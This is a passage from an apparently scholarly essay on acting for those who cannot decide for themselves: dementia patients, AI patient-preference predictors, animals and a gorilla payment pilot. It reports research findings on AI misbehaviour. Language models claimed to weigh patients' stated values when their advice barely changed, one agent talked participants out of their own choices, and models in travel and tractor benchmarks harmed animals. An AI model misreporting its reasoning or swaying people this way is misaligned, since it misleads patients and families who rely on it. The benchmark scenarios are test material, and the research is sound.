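The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser rejects that premise. She argues that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so a surrogate should do what is best for the patient as she is now. The encyclopedia entry traces this argument to a 1986 article. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) concluded that surrogates should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In slides on *Advance Care Planning*, she added practical reasons for limiting such directives, including that people face barriers to informed choice and are poor at predicting what life with dementia will be like.

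Dresser's main argument assumes that interests a patient no longer holds should not affect decisions made now. If that were true without exception, there would be no reason to carry out a dead man's funeral wishes for his sake. Dresser also raised the possibility that severe dementia replaces one person with another, who should not be subject to the earlier person's instructions. If so, it would be hard to explain why Margo still owns the savings she had before her dementia.

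In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska agrees with Dworkin that autonomy matters but thinks it requires much less than he did. She argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, which is more than wanting them. According to Carter's summary, people who value something think they are right to do so, tie their self-worth to it, and care about it apart from any experience it gives them. A patient may be unable to plan a visit to her sister and still believe that families should stay close. The surrogate's job is to help her act on that belief. Jaworska takes the capacity to value to be enough to give a patient's present views authority, even if the patient cannot act on them by herself.

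Carter suggests Dworkin could reply that dementia alters the mind, as a hallucinogenic drug does, and that someone who voices strange new convictions under such a drug would not want others to hold her to them later. But the drug wears off and she can then disown those convictions, while a patient with dementia may hold her new values for the rest of her life. Carter goes further than Jaworska in Margo's favour, arguing that a patient's present settled preferences should override her directive, at least when the treatment is painless and would save her life.

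Jaworska's account handles more cases well than the other two. It gives directives authority over unconscious patients, who no longer value anything, but not over people who still care about how they live. Its weakness is that someone has to decide whether a patient values an activity or merely likes it. The argument from values probably protects Margo if she is ashamed when she paints badly, but it may not if she only finds painting pleasant. In her encyclopedia entry, Jaworska argues that even patients who can no longer value anything may have an interest in survival strong enough to outweigh an earlier wish to die. On this view, a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life.

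In England, a properly witnessed refusal would bind Margo's doctors unless they had reasonable grounds to believe that she had not anticipated being happy and would have decided differently if she had. She could have prevented that argument by adding "even if I seem content" to the refusal.

The teacher's case is easier if she is calm in her own kitchen and frightened elsewhere, because her instruction and her present feelings then both favour keeping her at home, although Dresser's approach would give the falls and the gas a good deal of weight. If she no longer recognised the house and felt safer with company, only Dworkin's argument would give much reason to keep her there.

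### How well relatives predict and how firmly patients mean it

Most patients have not left a directive that covers the decision at hand, so a surrogate has to predict what they would want. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies of such predictions in a 2006 review. Patients said whether they would want treatment for various imagined illnesses, and their surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the predictions were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

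Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, attributes surrogates' errors to stress, cognitive bias and poor communication, and notes that surrogates often project their own hopes and fears onto the patient. These errors are one reason people are interested in software that predicts patients' wishes. Wrongly withholding a treatment can be more serious than wrongly giving one, because doctors can stop a treatment that a patient turns out not to want but cannot reverse a death.

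If the teacher's daughter were right 68 percent of the time, asking her would be worth about 2.5 in the earlier calculation, compared with 1.2 for moving the teacher immediately. But that assumes the daughter is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, and the 68 percent comes from questions about medical treatment, not care homes.

Patients also change their minds. In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014), Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues could calculate how many preferences stayed the same over time in 24 studies. In 17 of these, more than 70 percent did. Preferences were more stable among hospital patients and seriously ill people than among older adults without serious illness, which is a problem for directives that people write while they are well. The figures cannot show how preferences change after someone loses capacity, because researchers had to ask each person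 again.

Some patients do not want surrogates to follow their directives strictly. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, Sehgal, Galbraith and colleagues (1992) asked 150 patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and how much leeway a surrogate should have to override that answer in their best interests. Thirty-nine percent would allow no leeway, 19 percent a little, 11 percent a lot and 31 percent complete leeway. Patients who would allow no leeway wanted a delegate, while those who would allow complete leeway wanted what Rehfeld calls an instructed trustee. A surrogate who followed the latter group's directives to the letter would be ignoring part of what they had asked for.

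The study is small and old, but its second question would be easy for an AI agent to ask. When the teacher recorded her instruction, her agent could have asked whether it should still apply if she were in danger at home, or if she no longer seemed to mind where she lived. Her use of "never" suggests she would have allowed little leeway, but nobody asked her about either situation while she could still answer.

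## AI systems that predict what a patient would want

Relatives wrongly predict a patient's treatment choices about a third of the time, and some patients have no relative to ask. Bioethicists have therefore proposed patient preference predictors, programs that estimate what a patient who has lost capacity would choose. It is not obvious whether a doctor who follows such an estimate is obeying the patient or deciding for her.

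### From population surveys to a patient's own words

According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the idea goes back to 2007, but Annette Rid and David Wendler usually get the credit because they published a formal proposal in 2014. Researchers would survey a large sample of the public about their age, religion, education, health and values, and about which treatments they would want in various imagined illnesses. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient lost capacity, the model would use her characteristics to estimate the probability that she would want a particular treatment.

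In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) discuss S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She wrote no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her through a tube. A survey-based predictor might show that most young women of similar background would refuse, but S may not be like most of them.

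Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, therefore proposed a personalised predictor. Developers would fine-tune an existing language model by training it further on text by or about the patient. This text could include her emails, social media posts, medical records and transcripts of conversations with her doctors. It could also include her answers to questions about treatment, or her choices in a game that makes players trade one good against another. After she lost capacity, relatives could add what they knew. Developers could give her medical records more influence than her shopping history by training the model on them more times.

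The program would predict which treatment the patient would choose, how she would want others to make the decision (for example, how much to involve her family), and how strong and certain those preferences were.

Earp and colleagues want surrogates to keep whatever legal authority they have now and to treat the AI's prediction as one more piece of evidence. Ideally, patients would say in advance whether they want a predictor used, which data it may use, and how much weight it should have against their relatives' views. For patients who never said, the options include asking the surrogate for consent, using only public information, going ahead without consent, and not using a predictor. Earp and colleagues take no position on which is right.

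### Accuracy on real and synthetic patients

The ethicists Starke and Jox, who had doubted that a language model could overcome its inconsistencies well enough for this task, helped build the first working prototype using other machine-learning methods. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a test of the prototype that used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. One version used only demographic data, another used the kind of data found in medical records, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted whether participants would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) more accurately than the participants' partners did. The best accuracy was 70.6 percent.

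That is only slightly above the 68 percent that surrogates averaged in the pooled studies. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how people's answers divided. If 65 percent of people want CPR, a program that always predicts yes will be right 65 percent of the time without using any information about the individual patient. The comparison with partners is better evidence, because the program and the partners were predicting the same people's answers.

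Language models have achieved similar accuracy, but on synthetic patients. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 this way in two papers. For *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, they generated 50 patients from the answers of people with a history of cancer. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices between treatments, GPT-4 predicted 20 more with 70.5 percent accuracy. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), GPT-4 predicted one choice for each of 605 synthetic kidney patients. It was right 75.5 percent of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80 percent after seeing five. A statistical formula produced the kidney patients' choices, so they were probably more regular than real people's would be.

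Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, hope for more. They cite a study that interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and then had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. The model matched people's answers about 85 percent as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. Earp and colleagues wrote that 85 percent accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the study's figure is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers, the model matches 68 percent, which is the surrogates' average. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that the model in that study was given the whole interview when it answered, whereas a fine-tuned predictor would have to learn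 from years of scattered messages.

Researchers cannot directly test whether a prediction was right for a patient who has lost capacity. Even if she recovers, her answer may differ from what she would have chosen before. Researchers can only compare predictors and relatives on people who can still say what they want, as the Swiss study did.

### What it means to agree with one's own proxy

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, let people train a proxy and judge its decisions. Fifteen participants, aged 41 to 68, came to four workshops in Singapore. Each told ACPAgent, a program running on GPT-4o, which daily activities mattered to them, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios in which their health got worse. In each, they decided whether to have CPR, saw the agent's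 recommendation and reasons, and said whether they agreed. Their answers and comments went into the agent's prompt for the next scenario, and the training changed only this prompt.

Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 percent). But in nine of those cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant then changed their mind. The agent's recommendation matched the participant's initial choice in only 56 cases (74.7 percent).

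The paper lists every decision, so readers can compare the agent with a much cruder method that assigns everyone the group's most common answer to each scenario.

| Scenario | Participants who chose CPR | Agent matched | Most common answer matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatable illness | 12 of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Incurable cancer, one to two years to live | 8 of 15 | 12 | 8 |
| Bedbound after chemotherapy | 3 of 15 | 8 | 12 |
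| Nursing home, heavy costs | 6 of 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Weeks to live, family in conflict | 3 of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 32 of 75 | 56 | 53 |

The crude method relies on hindsight, and fifteen people is a very small sample. Even so, the personal information gave the agent only three more matches overall than the crude method. It helped where the group was divided but made the predictions worse in the chemotherapy scenario, where the agent recommended CPR for five people who had refused it.

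The 86.7 percent therefore measures how acceptable people found the recommendations after reading the reasons for them. That is useful for judging a tool that helps people think through their own wishes, which is how several participants wanted to use it. It is much less useful for judging a proxy for someone who has lost capacity, because that patient cannot read the reasons or correct the agent. The nine reversals are also ambiguous, because the agent may have pointed out something that followed from the participants' own values, or it may simply have been persuasive. Showing some participants a deliberately reversed recommendation, with equally fluent reasons, would help to separate these two explanations.

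The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page about a predictor now in development, already cites the 86.7 percent agreement as an early result but does not mention the reversals.

### How far a stated value moves the advice

A predictor also has to use the information it has about a patient. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether models do this when the patient's values are stated outright. Four models (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) recommended treatment in two cases drawn from American care notes, one involving a patient on chemotherapy and the other a patient with chest discomfort. Each case had thirteen versions, for a total of 104 trials across the four models. One version stated no preferences, and the other twelve each added a sentence from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered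 more than its length.

Each model rated how aggressive its own recommendation was, from 1 to 5. Basu measured sensitivity to the patient's values as:

sensitivity = |rating with the stated value − rating without it| / 4

The largest possible change on the scale is 4 points. Average sensitivity, measured as a share of that maximum, ran from 0.13 for Gemini (about half a point) to 0.27 for DeepSeek (just over one point). The paper also describes this range as 3 to 7 percent of the maximum, but its own index gives 13 to 27 percent. When the patient's statement implied a direction, DeepSeek's ratings always moved that way, while Gemini's did so 62.5 percent of the time.

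When patients stated no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude and Gemini each averaged 2.0. These patients would get more aggressive treatment advice from one product than from another, and the 1.5-point gap is larger than the average effect of anything patients said.

Small shifts are not always a fault, because some preferences should not change the treatment and a model that starts at 2.0 can become only one point more cautious. The ratings are also the models' own, for just two cases, and newer models have replaced those that Basu tested. More worryingly, every model reported taking the patient's values into account in every trial that included any. A daughter who reads that a recommendation reflects her mother's wish for comfort cannot tell whether the wish affected it. GPT-5.2 became slightly less sensitive to the patient's values when asked to list them before answering.

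### Group traits and personal evidence

Critics of the survey-based predictor argued that respect for a patient requires more than a correct guess. A program might refuse a feeding tube for S because other 26-year-old women would refuse one. Even if S would have refused it too, her age would not have been her reason. Some critics hold that a surrogate should rely only on reasons and evidence that the patient would have considered relevant.

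Earp and colleagues answered that nobody holds relatives to this standard. If S had told her husband last month that she would refuse a feeding tube, doctors would accept his report even if he did not know her reasons. This reply works for the husband because he is reporting what S said, but it does not cover a program that infers her answer from what other people said, which is why the personalised version matters to the argument.

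Marchegiani argues that the personalised version has the same problem. If the patient's messages contain evidence about the decision, the family should read them directly, with the dates and surrounding conversation that fine-tuning removes. If they contain no such evidence, the model relies on patterns from its general training, so the prediction again depends on other people, although it may now sound like the patient.

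Evidence of a patient's wishes can also conflict. In Marchegiani's example, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that forbids withdrawing life support from paralysed people, and she often wrote about this. Recently she told a close friend that she was having doubts, but she repeated the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. A fine-tuned model would tend to reproduce the view that appears most often, which is the one she had begun to doubt.

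Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a search tool that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word, sorted into those for and against treatment. This is a better default than a single answer, though it exposes more of the patient's private life, including what other people wrote to her. The sorting still depends on guesses about what the patient meant. Marchegiani's sample results count "My faith is a big part of who I am" as evidence that Alice might want treatment, and her registration as an organ donor as evidence that she might not.

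Evidence of what a patient would want can be indirect. She may never have mentioned feeding tubes but have written a great deal about independence, pain and her children. A model might combine such remarks better than a tired relative could, which would make it worth having in these cases, but nobody has yet shown that one can.

### Pressure on families

A family would find it hard to ignore a program that seemed to predict the patient's wishes accurately. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if predictors became accurate enough, relatives and doctors might have a moral or even legal duty to follow them instead of doing what they believed was best for the patient. A language model's answers can also sound equally confident whether they rest on strong evidence or none.

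Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to use the predictor, unless the patient had wanted it, and that relatives already have to justify their views when doctors disagree. They add that a conflicting prediction might make a son notice that he is arguing from his own grief or the cost of care. They also want the predictor to report how uncertain it is. On the family's special role, they cite a finding that only 21.8 percent of patients still prioritized their relatives' involvement after learning how often surrogates are wrong.

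The pressure to defer to a prediction is stronger than these replies suggest. The participants in Singapore were deciding about their own lives and had already committed to an answer, yet they gave way in nine of the nineteen cases where the agent contradicted them. A husband who is guessing what his wife would want has less basis for resisting. Asking him to write down his own view and his reasons before he sees the prediction would at least preserve an independent opinion.

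### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

A predictor's overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy for a minority of patients. If a predictor is right for 73 percent of a group that makes up nine tenths of patients, but for only 50 percent of everyone else (no better than a coin flip), its overall accuracy is still about 71 percent.

Ahmad examines the use of AI to predict whether a patient would want a do-not-resuscitate order. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have one. Some of the difference reflects what people want, and some reflects mistrust of hospitals and poor communication. A model trained on past orders would reproduce the whole difference, including the part caused by mistrust and poor communication. Forcing the model to recommend the order equally often for every group would be no better, because it would override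 real differences in belief. Ahmad wants auditors to find out where a difference comes from before anyone corrects it.

Personal data should help, and Ahmad expects individual models to do much better than population ones. But medical records contain the least information about the preferences of marginalised patients. If Marchegiani is right about how models fill gaps, a personalised predictor would rely most on general data for these patients, even though those data describe them worst.

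Because wrongly withholding treatment can be worse than wrongly giving it, Ahmad suggests penalising wrong recommendations against resuscitation more heavily. If p is the probability that the patient would refuse, the program should recommend the order only when:

p > harm of wrongly withholding / (harm of wrongly withholding + harm of wrongly resuscitating)

If wrongly withholding treatment is as bad as wrongly giving it, the threshold for withholding is a 50 percent chance that the patient would refuse. If wrongly withholding it is four times as bad, the threshold is 80 percent. On the same evidence, a patient with a 70 percent chance of refusing would get an order to withhold treatment under the first threshold but not the second. Someone has to choose the ratio between the two harms, and patients would choose different ratios, since some fear unwanted survival more than death.

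### Whether a predicted wish is a wish

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should decide the same way. A predictor can help only with the question, while the philosopher Marco Annoni's objection concerns the moral claim. According to Marchegiani, Annoni holds that respecting autonomy means following preferences that the patient expressed through an act of self-determination. A directive is such an act, unlike a habit of complaining about hospitals in emails, however reliably that habit predicts what the patient would have said.

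Annoni is right that a prediction lacks the authority of a decision. If S had signed a refusal, her parents could not set it aside just because a program estimated a 90 percent chance that she would now think differently. But a prediction can still have value when a patient has decided nothing. Someone else must then decide, and it is more respectful to ask what she would have wanted than to ignore the question.

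A predictor estimates what instruction a patient would have given. It is not a delegate, because it has no actual instruction to carry out. Its estimate also depends on choices the patient did not make. Developers decide which of her words to include, how much weight to give them, and how much certainty to require before the program recommends anything. They also decide what to predict. On a BMJ blog, developers of a resuscitation assistant listed several possible targets, including the resuscitation status a patient had, the one she would have wanted, and the one she and her doctor would probably have agreed on.

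Earp and colleagues have moved their predictor towards the trustee model. They now aim to predict which treatment fits the patient's deeper values, rather than which she would in fact have chosen. In their example, a patient refused intravenous drugs only because of a morbid fear of needles, and they think her surrogates should not refuse the drugs on her behalf. That seems sensible in this case, but somebody has to decide which of a patient's refusals come from fear and which from conviction. The result then partly reflects somebody's judgement of her interests, even if the program presents it as her wish.

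Patients can reduce this problem while they are still competent. Commentators whom Earp and colleagues cite suggest that a predictor could draft a directive for the person to correct and approve. Once she approves it, the directive expresses her own wishes, and her surrogate can act as a delegate. Other tools help people work out what they want without predicting it. *PreCare* (Hsu, Chou and colleagues, 2025) describes a website whose AI assistants interview users about their values, answer medical questions and go through the consequences of each choice. In a comparison with twelve participants, the assistants improved people's knowledge and their confidence in their decisions. A social worker explained why such questioning matters by telling Hsu and colleagues about a patient who had said nothing during a consultation and chosen every available treatment. The patient's wish to die with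 dignity emerged only after shocked relatives kept asking.

A person could also authorise a predictor without seeing its answers, by choosing its data and telling her surrogate to rely on it. The surrogate would then follow her instruction about how to decide, much as Rehfeld's instructed trustee does, and the program's estimate would determine what the surrogate decides.

The retired teacher did neither, but she left an instruction, and a prediction from her old emails should not override it. Her agent could use those emails more narrowly, to find out whether she had ever considered the danger she is now in. If she once wrote that she would rather die in a fire at home than live safely in a care home, the night with the gas changes little. A general prediction would be less trustworthy, because a developer who regarded her dread of care homes as something like a fear of needles could build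 a program that read the same emails and recommended the move.

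## Acting for animals

Animals express wishes through their behaviour, but everyday behaviour shows only how an animal responds to the options it already has. A hen that has always lived in a cage cannot show whether she would rather live outdoors. Since the 1970s, biologists have therefore run experiments that give animals new options and record what they do.

### What animals choose and what they will pay

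In a choice test, an animal can go to either of two places, and researchers count how often it picks each. One early result contradicted expert advice about something hens can feel for themselves, the comfort of a cage floor. In 1965 the Brambell Committee, which advised the British government on farm animals, opposed floors of fine hexagonal wire because it thought hens would find them uncomfortable. Hughes and Black (1973), in *The preference of domestic hens for different types of battery cage floor*, let hens choose and found that they preferred the fine wire to a heavier mesh.

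In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), the zoologist Marian Dawkins gave hens a choice between a battery cage and an outdoor run. Hens that had lived in cages tended to choose the cage at first, but came to prefer the run once they had some experience of it. A single choice may therefore show only what an animal is used to.

Choice tests also don't show how much an animal cares. Someone who picks tea over coffee does not suffer when the tea runs out. Dawkins proposed measuring the strength of a preference as economists measure demand, by charging a price. The animal has to press a lever or push a heavy door, and researchers raise the price to see how much less it takes:

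elasticity = percentage change in amount taken / percentage change in price

If a hen eats nearly as much when she has to peck twice as many times for the same amount of food, the elasticity of her demand is close to zero and food is a necessity for her. If she quickly gives something up as the number of pecks required rises, it is closer to a luxury.

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) used this method in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*. They gave 16 caged mink access to seven compartments. Six held a pool of water, a second nest, a raised platform, a tunnel, toys, and a changing set of new objects, and the seventh was empty. They then added weight to the entrance doors in steps, up to 1.25 kilograms. The mink worked hardest to reach the pool. When the researchers shut them out of it for a day, the stress hormone cortisol in their urine rose about as much as it did after a day without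 food. This suggests that losing the pool distressed the mink. But they had already used the pool, so the experiment does not show that a mink that has never swum misses water.

An animal may also work hard for something that harms it, like Vink's dogs outside the infected park. Laboratory rats with unlimited access to cocaine have kept pressing a lever for it until they died.

Dawkins's later work reduces welfare assessment to two questions: are the animals healthy, and do they have what they want? A vet can answer the first as a trustee would, by judging the animals' interests, while the second requires evidence of their preferences. Health and preferences sometimes conflict. For example, a dog with a broken leg wants to run, but a good carer will stop it. Vink adds that the carer should still give weight to the dog's frustration, because that is bad for the dog too.

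### Having a say or having a guardian

In *Zoopolis*, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka (2011) argue that domesticated animals should be citizens with a say in how they live. They draw on work about people with severe intellectual disabilities, who can often show what they want to someone who knows them well. Donaldson and Kymlicka call this dependent agency, the ability to act on one's own wishes with another's help. A sheep, for example, can show which field and companions she prefers, and a carer who knows her can act on that and then see whether she seems content. The approach resembles the UN disability committee's demand that states help disabled people make their own decisions instead of deciding for them. For wild animals, which mostly avoid people and manage without them, Donaldson and Kymlicka propose something closer to national sovereignty, with a right to their territory.

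Vink, by contrast, applies Burke's trustee model to animals, although Burke's account of trusteeship never mentioned them. Animal representatives might hold reserved seats in parliament or sit on a commission with a veto. The representatives would follow an animal's harmful preference only if the animal understood the consequences, which is rare.

Vink explains why such trustees might abuse their power by borrowing an argument from the philosopher James Mill, who held that rulers can be trusted when their interests largely match those of the people they rule. Taxpayers who set taxes will have to pay them, for example, but human trustees do not have to live in the conditions they set for farm animals.

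One remedy is to choose trustees by their record, as in Mansbridge's selection model. An appointing body might favour vets and animal shelter volunteers, and exclude butchers and people convicted of cruelty. Vink doubts that this would be enough. Some vets care little about animals, and someone who profits from exploiting animals might seek the post for that reason. The criteria could also favour a particular view of what animals need. Members of animal rights groups may share opinions about farming as well as a concern for animals, so a panel drawn only from them would prejudge disputed questions. Vink concludes that changes to political institutions cannot adequately protect animals on their own, and also looks to legal protections, such as rights or a constitutional duty.

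Dependent agency works best where a carer knows the individual and can easily reverse a decision, as with a sheep's choice of field. It does not prevent abuse, since a farmer who interprets his sheep's wishes also profits from the sheep. No one can know millions of pigs individually, so laws about them need other kinds of evidence, some of which demand tests can provide. If a trustee setting cage regulations ignored how hard the mink in the experiment worked to reach a pool, the trustee would have to explain why.

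### Wallets for mountain gorillas

In Rwanda, a startup called Tehanu has tried giving animals money. Its founder, the writer Jonathan Ledgard, had set out the idea in his essay *Interspecies Money* (2021). He argued that markets price wild animals only as body parts. By one estimate, a living African forest elephant provides services worth $1.75 million, while its tusks sell for $40,000. Ledgard proposed a bank that would issue digital currency to wild animals. Each animal would own its money through a "digital twin", an online record of its identity, while computers and human proxies expressed its "simple preferences". The money would pay local people for work that helped the animal survive.

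Tehanu's pilot covered a family of 19 mountain gorillas in Volcanoes National Park. In August 2024 the family received a digital identity and a wallet, and Tehanu completed what Gilman and Rusagara (2024) called the first payment between species. Cameras identify each gorilla by its nose print, and software works out what the gorillas need. A local person then does the job, such as removing a poacher's snare (nocash.ro, *Animal Hackers*, 2025), and receives payment from the wallet by phone.

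The gorillas have no part in setting these priorities. Adastra, the technology firm that helped build the system, says on its page *Gorillas with Digital Wallets?* (2025) that an AI model analysed hundreds of scientific papers, field data and biological observations, then ranked gorillas' needs, including safety, food and health. Tehanu and its partners chose the material and built the model. Ledgard had already decided in his essay that each animal would first buy the collection of data about itself.

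Adastra also reports that the model identified the gorillas' true priorities more accurately than scientists did, because it had no human bias. The page gives no figures, and the claim is hard to make sense of, because deciding whether the model or the scientists were right would require a third source of evidence, and Adastra names none. The model also learned largely from scientists' papers, so any bias in them could affect the ranking.

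The gorillas' own behaviour could serve as that third source. In 2012, staff of the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund watched young gorillas in the same park take apart poachers' snares, which is better evidence that gorillas want snares gone than any ranking. Trackers could also record which feeding areas the family returns to after people have worked there. *No Monkey Business* by alfredohs describes how experimenters taught capuchin monkeys to swap metal discs for food, and the monkeys bought more of a treat when it became cheaper. The gorillas make no such purchases themselves, because the software spends their money for them.

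Gilman and Rusagara accurately describe Tehanu as "acting as a trustee", because it acts on a judgment of the gorillas' interests. Talk of gorillas expressing preferences wrongly makes it sound like a delegate. Tosca Tindall, a co-founder, told Finextra that the company was still deciding whether the platform should work for individuals, species or whole landscapes. Treating one sick gorilla and buying land for the next generation are both good uses of money, but they benefit different parties.

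Neither the Finextra interview nor Adastra's page names anyone who can overrule the ranking, and a ranger who disagreed with it would need to know whom to tell. Several parties probably could overrule it, since Tehanu can change the software, the park authorities control access, and the funders can stop paying. ExplorersWeb's *Startup Uses AI to Give Animals Bank Accounts* reports that the money came from existing conservation funds. If so, the pilot changed who directed the spending but did not increase it.

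The project's record is limited. It has shown that software can identify gorillas and pay people for tasks. In early 2025 it planned to expand across Rwanda in 2026, but there seems to be no published evidence that it has done so, or that the gorillas in the pilot are better off than they would be under ordinary conservation work.

### Reading the calls of pigs

Software that interprets animals' calls comes closer to using their own expressions. Briefer, Sypherd and colleagues (2022), in *Classification of pig calls produced from birth to slaughter according to their emotional valence and context of production*, collected 7,414 calls from 411 pigs in situations that included nursing, reunion with a companion, fighting, castration and waiting for slaughter. A neural network distinguished calls made in good situations from calls made in bad ones with about 92 percent accuracy. A system with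 a microphone in a barn might use the same method to warn a farmer when pigs are in distress.

The researchers, however, decided which situations to label good or bad. Labelling castration as bad is uncontroversial, but if pigs dislike a situation the researchers labelled as good, the network's output will not reveal the mistake. Demand tests could check the labels, since a pig that pushes a heavy door to leave a place probably does not enjoy being there.

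The farmer is also the software's principal. He can use its alarms to treat sick pigs sooner, or to find out how tightly he can crowd pigs before they fall ill. Wild Animal Initiative's *AI is learning to talk to wild animals* reports a call for guidelines that would keep such tools from benefiting industries that systematically overlook animals' interests.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How does the world feel about the possibility of understanding other species?* surveyed 1,057 people in 67 countries, and 84.9 percent wanted strict rules on how companies that profit from animals use AI to understand them. If AI revealed more about animals' needs, 42.6 percent would give an animal the right to a representative such as a lawyer. But when asked to choose among three ways to protect animals, only 11.8 percent chose legal rights and representation, while 63.2 percent chose building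 relationships with them.

### What language models do when nobody mentions animals

Most AI agents whose decisions affect animals will work for someone else. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents. A customer asked for something like an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, without mentioning animals. The model could book one of seven options, including a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and a flamenco show. The test used thirteen such requests, each in four versions that varied the prices, ratings and order of the options.

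No model avoided harming animals more often than the 65 percent expected from random choice. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 64.7 percent, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 avoided harm only 19 percent of the time. Chance is a harsh baseline because the harmful option was always the best match for the request. A faithful delegate of the customer might well book the bullfight, and so might a human travel agent, though nobody has yet compared the models with human agents. When the instructions described the travel company as one that cares about people, animals and places, safe choices rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, so the models could take animals into account when they had a reason to.

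The models treated similar harms differently. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 percent of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1 percent of the time. They tended to avoid activities more often when animal welfare made up a larger share of public discussion about them, with a correlation of 0.58 across only thirteen activities. If this pattern holds up, a model acting as a trustee for animals would protect them more from harms that people already criticise than from harms that people take for granted.

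*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) is a farm game in which nine models each drove two tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go round it, which usually used 2 units of fuel out of about 200. Each tractor had enough fuel to spare every animal and still finish the harvest. Driving over a rock used 10 units, and the models almost never did it, so they understood the controls.

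One set of instructions scored the crew on deliveries, teamwork and morality. It left morality undefined and told the model to act as it thought a moral agent should, which is close to telling a trustee to use its own judgment. The other set left morality out. The table gives the percentage of encounters in which the model drove over the animal.

| Model | Told to act morally | Morality not mentioned |
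|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7 | 100 |
| Mistral Small | 88.8 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8 | 98.8 |

The ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over 17.8 percent of the animals when told to act morally, but its other run was faulty, so the two cannot be compared. The moral instruction had little effect on Mistral Small and GPT-4o mini, which do not reason before they answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 with its reasoning switched off drove over 94.3 percent of the animals even when given that instruction.

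Some models also drove over more animals when going round them took more fuel. As the fuel needed rose from 1 unit to 8, the share of animals Claude Sonnet 5 drove over rose from about 17 percent to 38.7 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95 percent at 8 units.

All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. In written tests from 2025, however, Jotautaitė and colleagues found that models tended to justify harming farmed animals but declined to justify harming other animals. The two studies group animals differently, but a model's answers about animals evidently don't reliably predict how it will treat them.

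No real animal was at risk, and some models noted in their reasoning that they were playing a game, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a model would drive a real tractor. The differences between instructions are more informative because the game stayed the same. Four bullet points about how the tractor works, which never mentioned animals, raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from about 3 percent to 18 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4 percent to 39 percent. Filler text of the same length had no such effect. The moral instruction did not stop the models from taking a neighbour's corn, perhaps because the game never paused to prompt them about it.

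Telling a model to use its own judgment therefore gives animals very uneven protection, which depends on the model and on the rest of its instructions. Protection was much better when the instructions listed the treatment of animals among the things scored, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both drove over fewer than 1 percent of them. But this is the easy part of a trustee's job, because it takes no expertise to know that driving a tractor over a pig harms it. Naming animals in the instructions would not help Tehanu's software decide whether a gorilla family needs a vet more than it needs land.

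The easy part could come up if mice got into the retired teacher's kitchen. If her agent had only instructions about her budget and a general request to be ethical, it might order glue traps, on which mice die slowly. Her daughter could prevent this by telling the agent to consider the mice's suffering and specifying how much extra it may spend to avoid that suffering.

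## Hungary's commissioner for future generations

From 2008 to 2011, Hungary had a parliamentary commissioner for future generations, whose work included protecting the interests of people not yet born. He was an ombudsman, an official whom a parliament chooses to investigate complaints about public bodies. He had 35 staff and could challenge government decisions in court.

### The campaign for a commissioner

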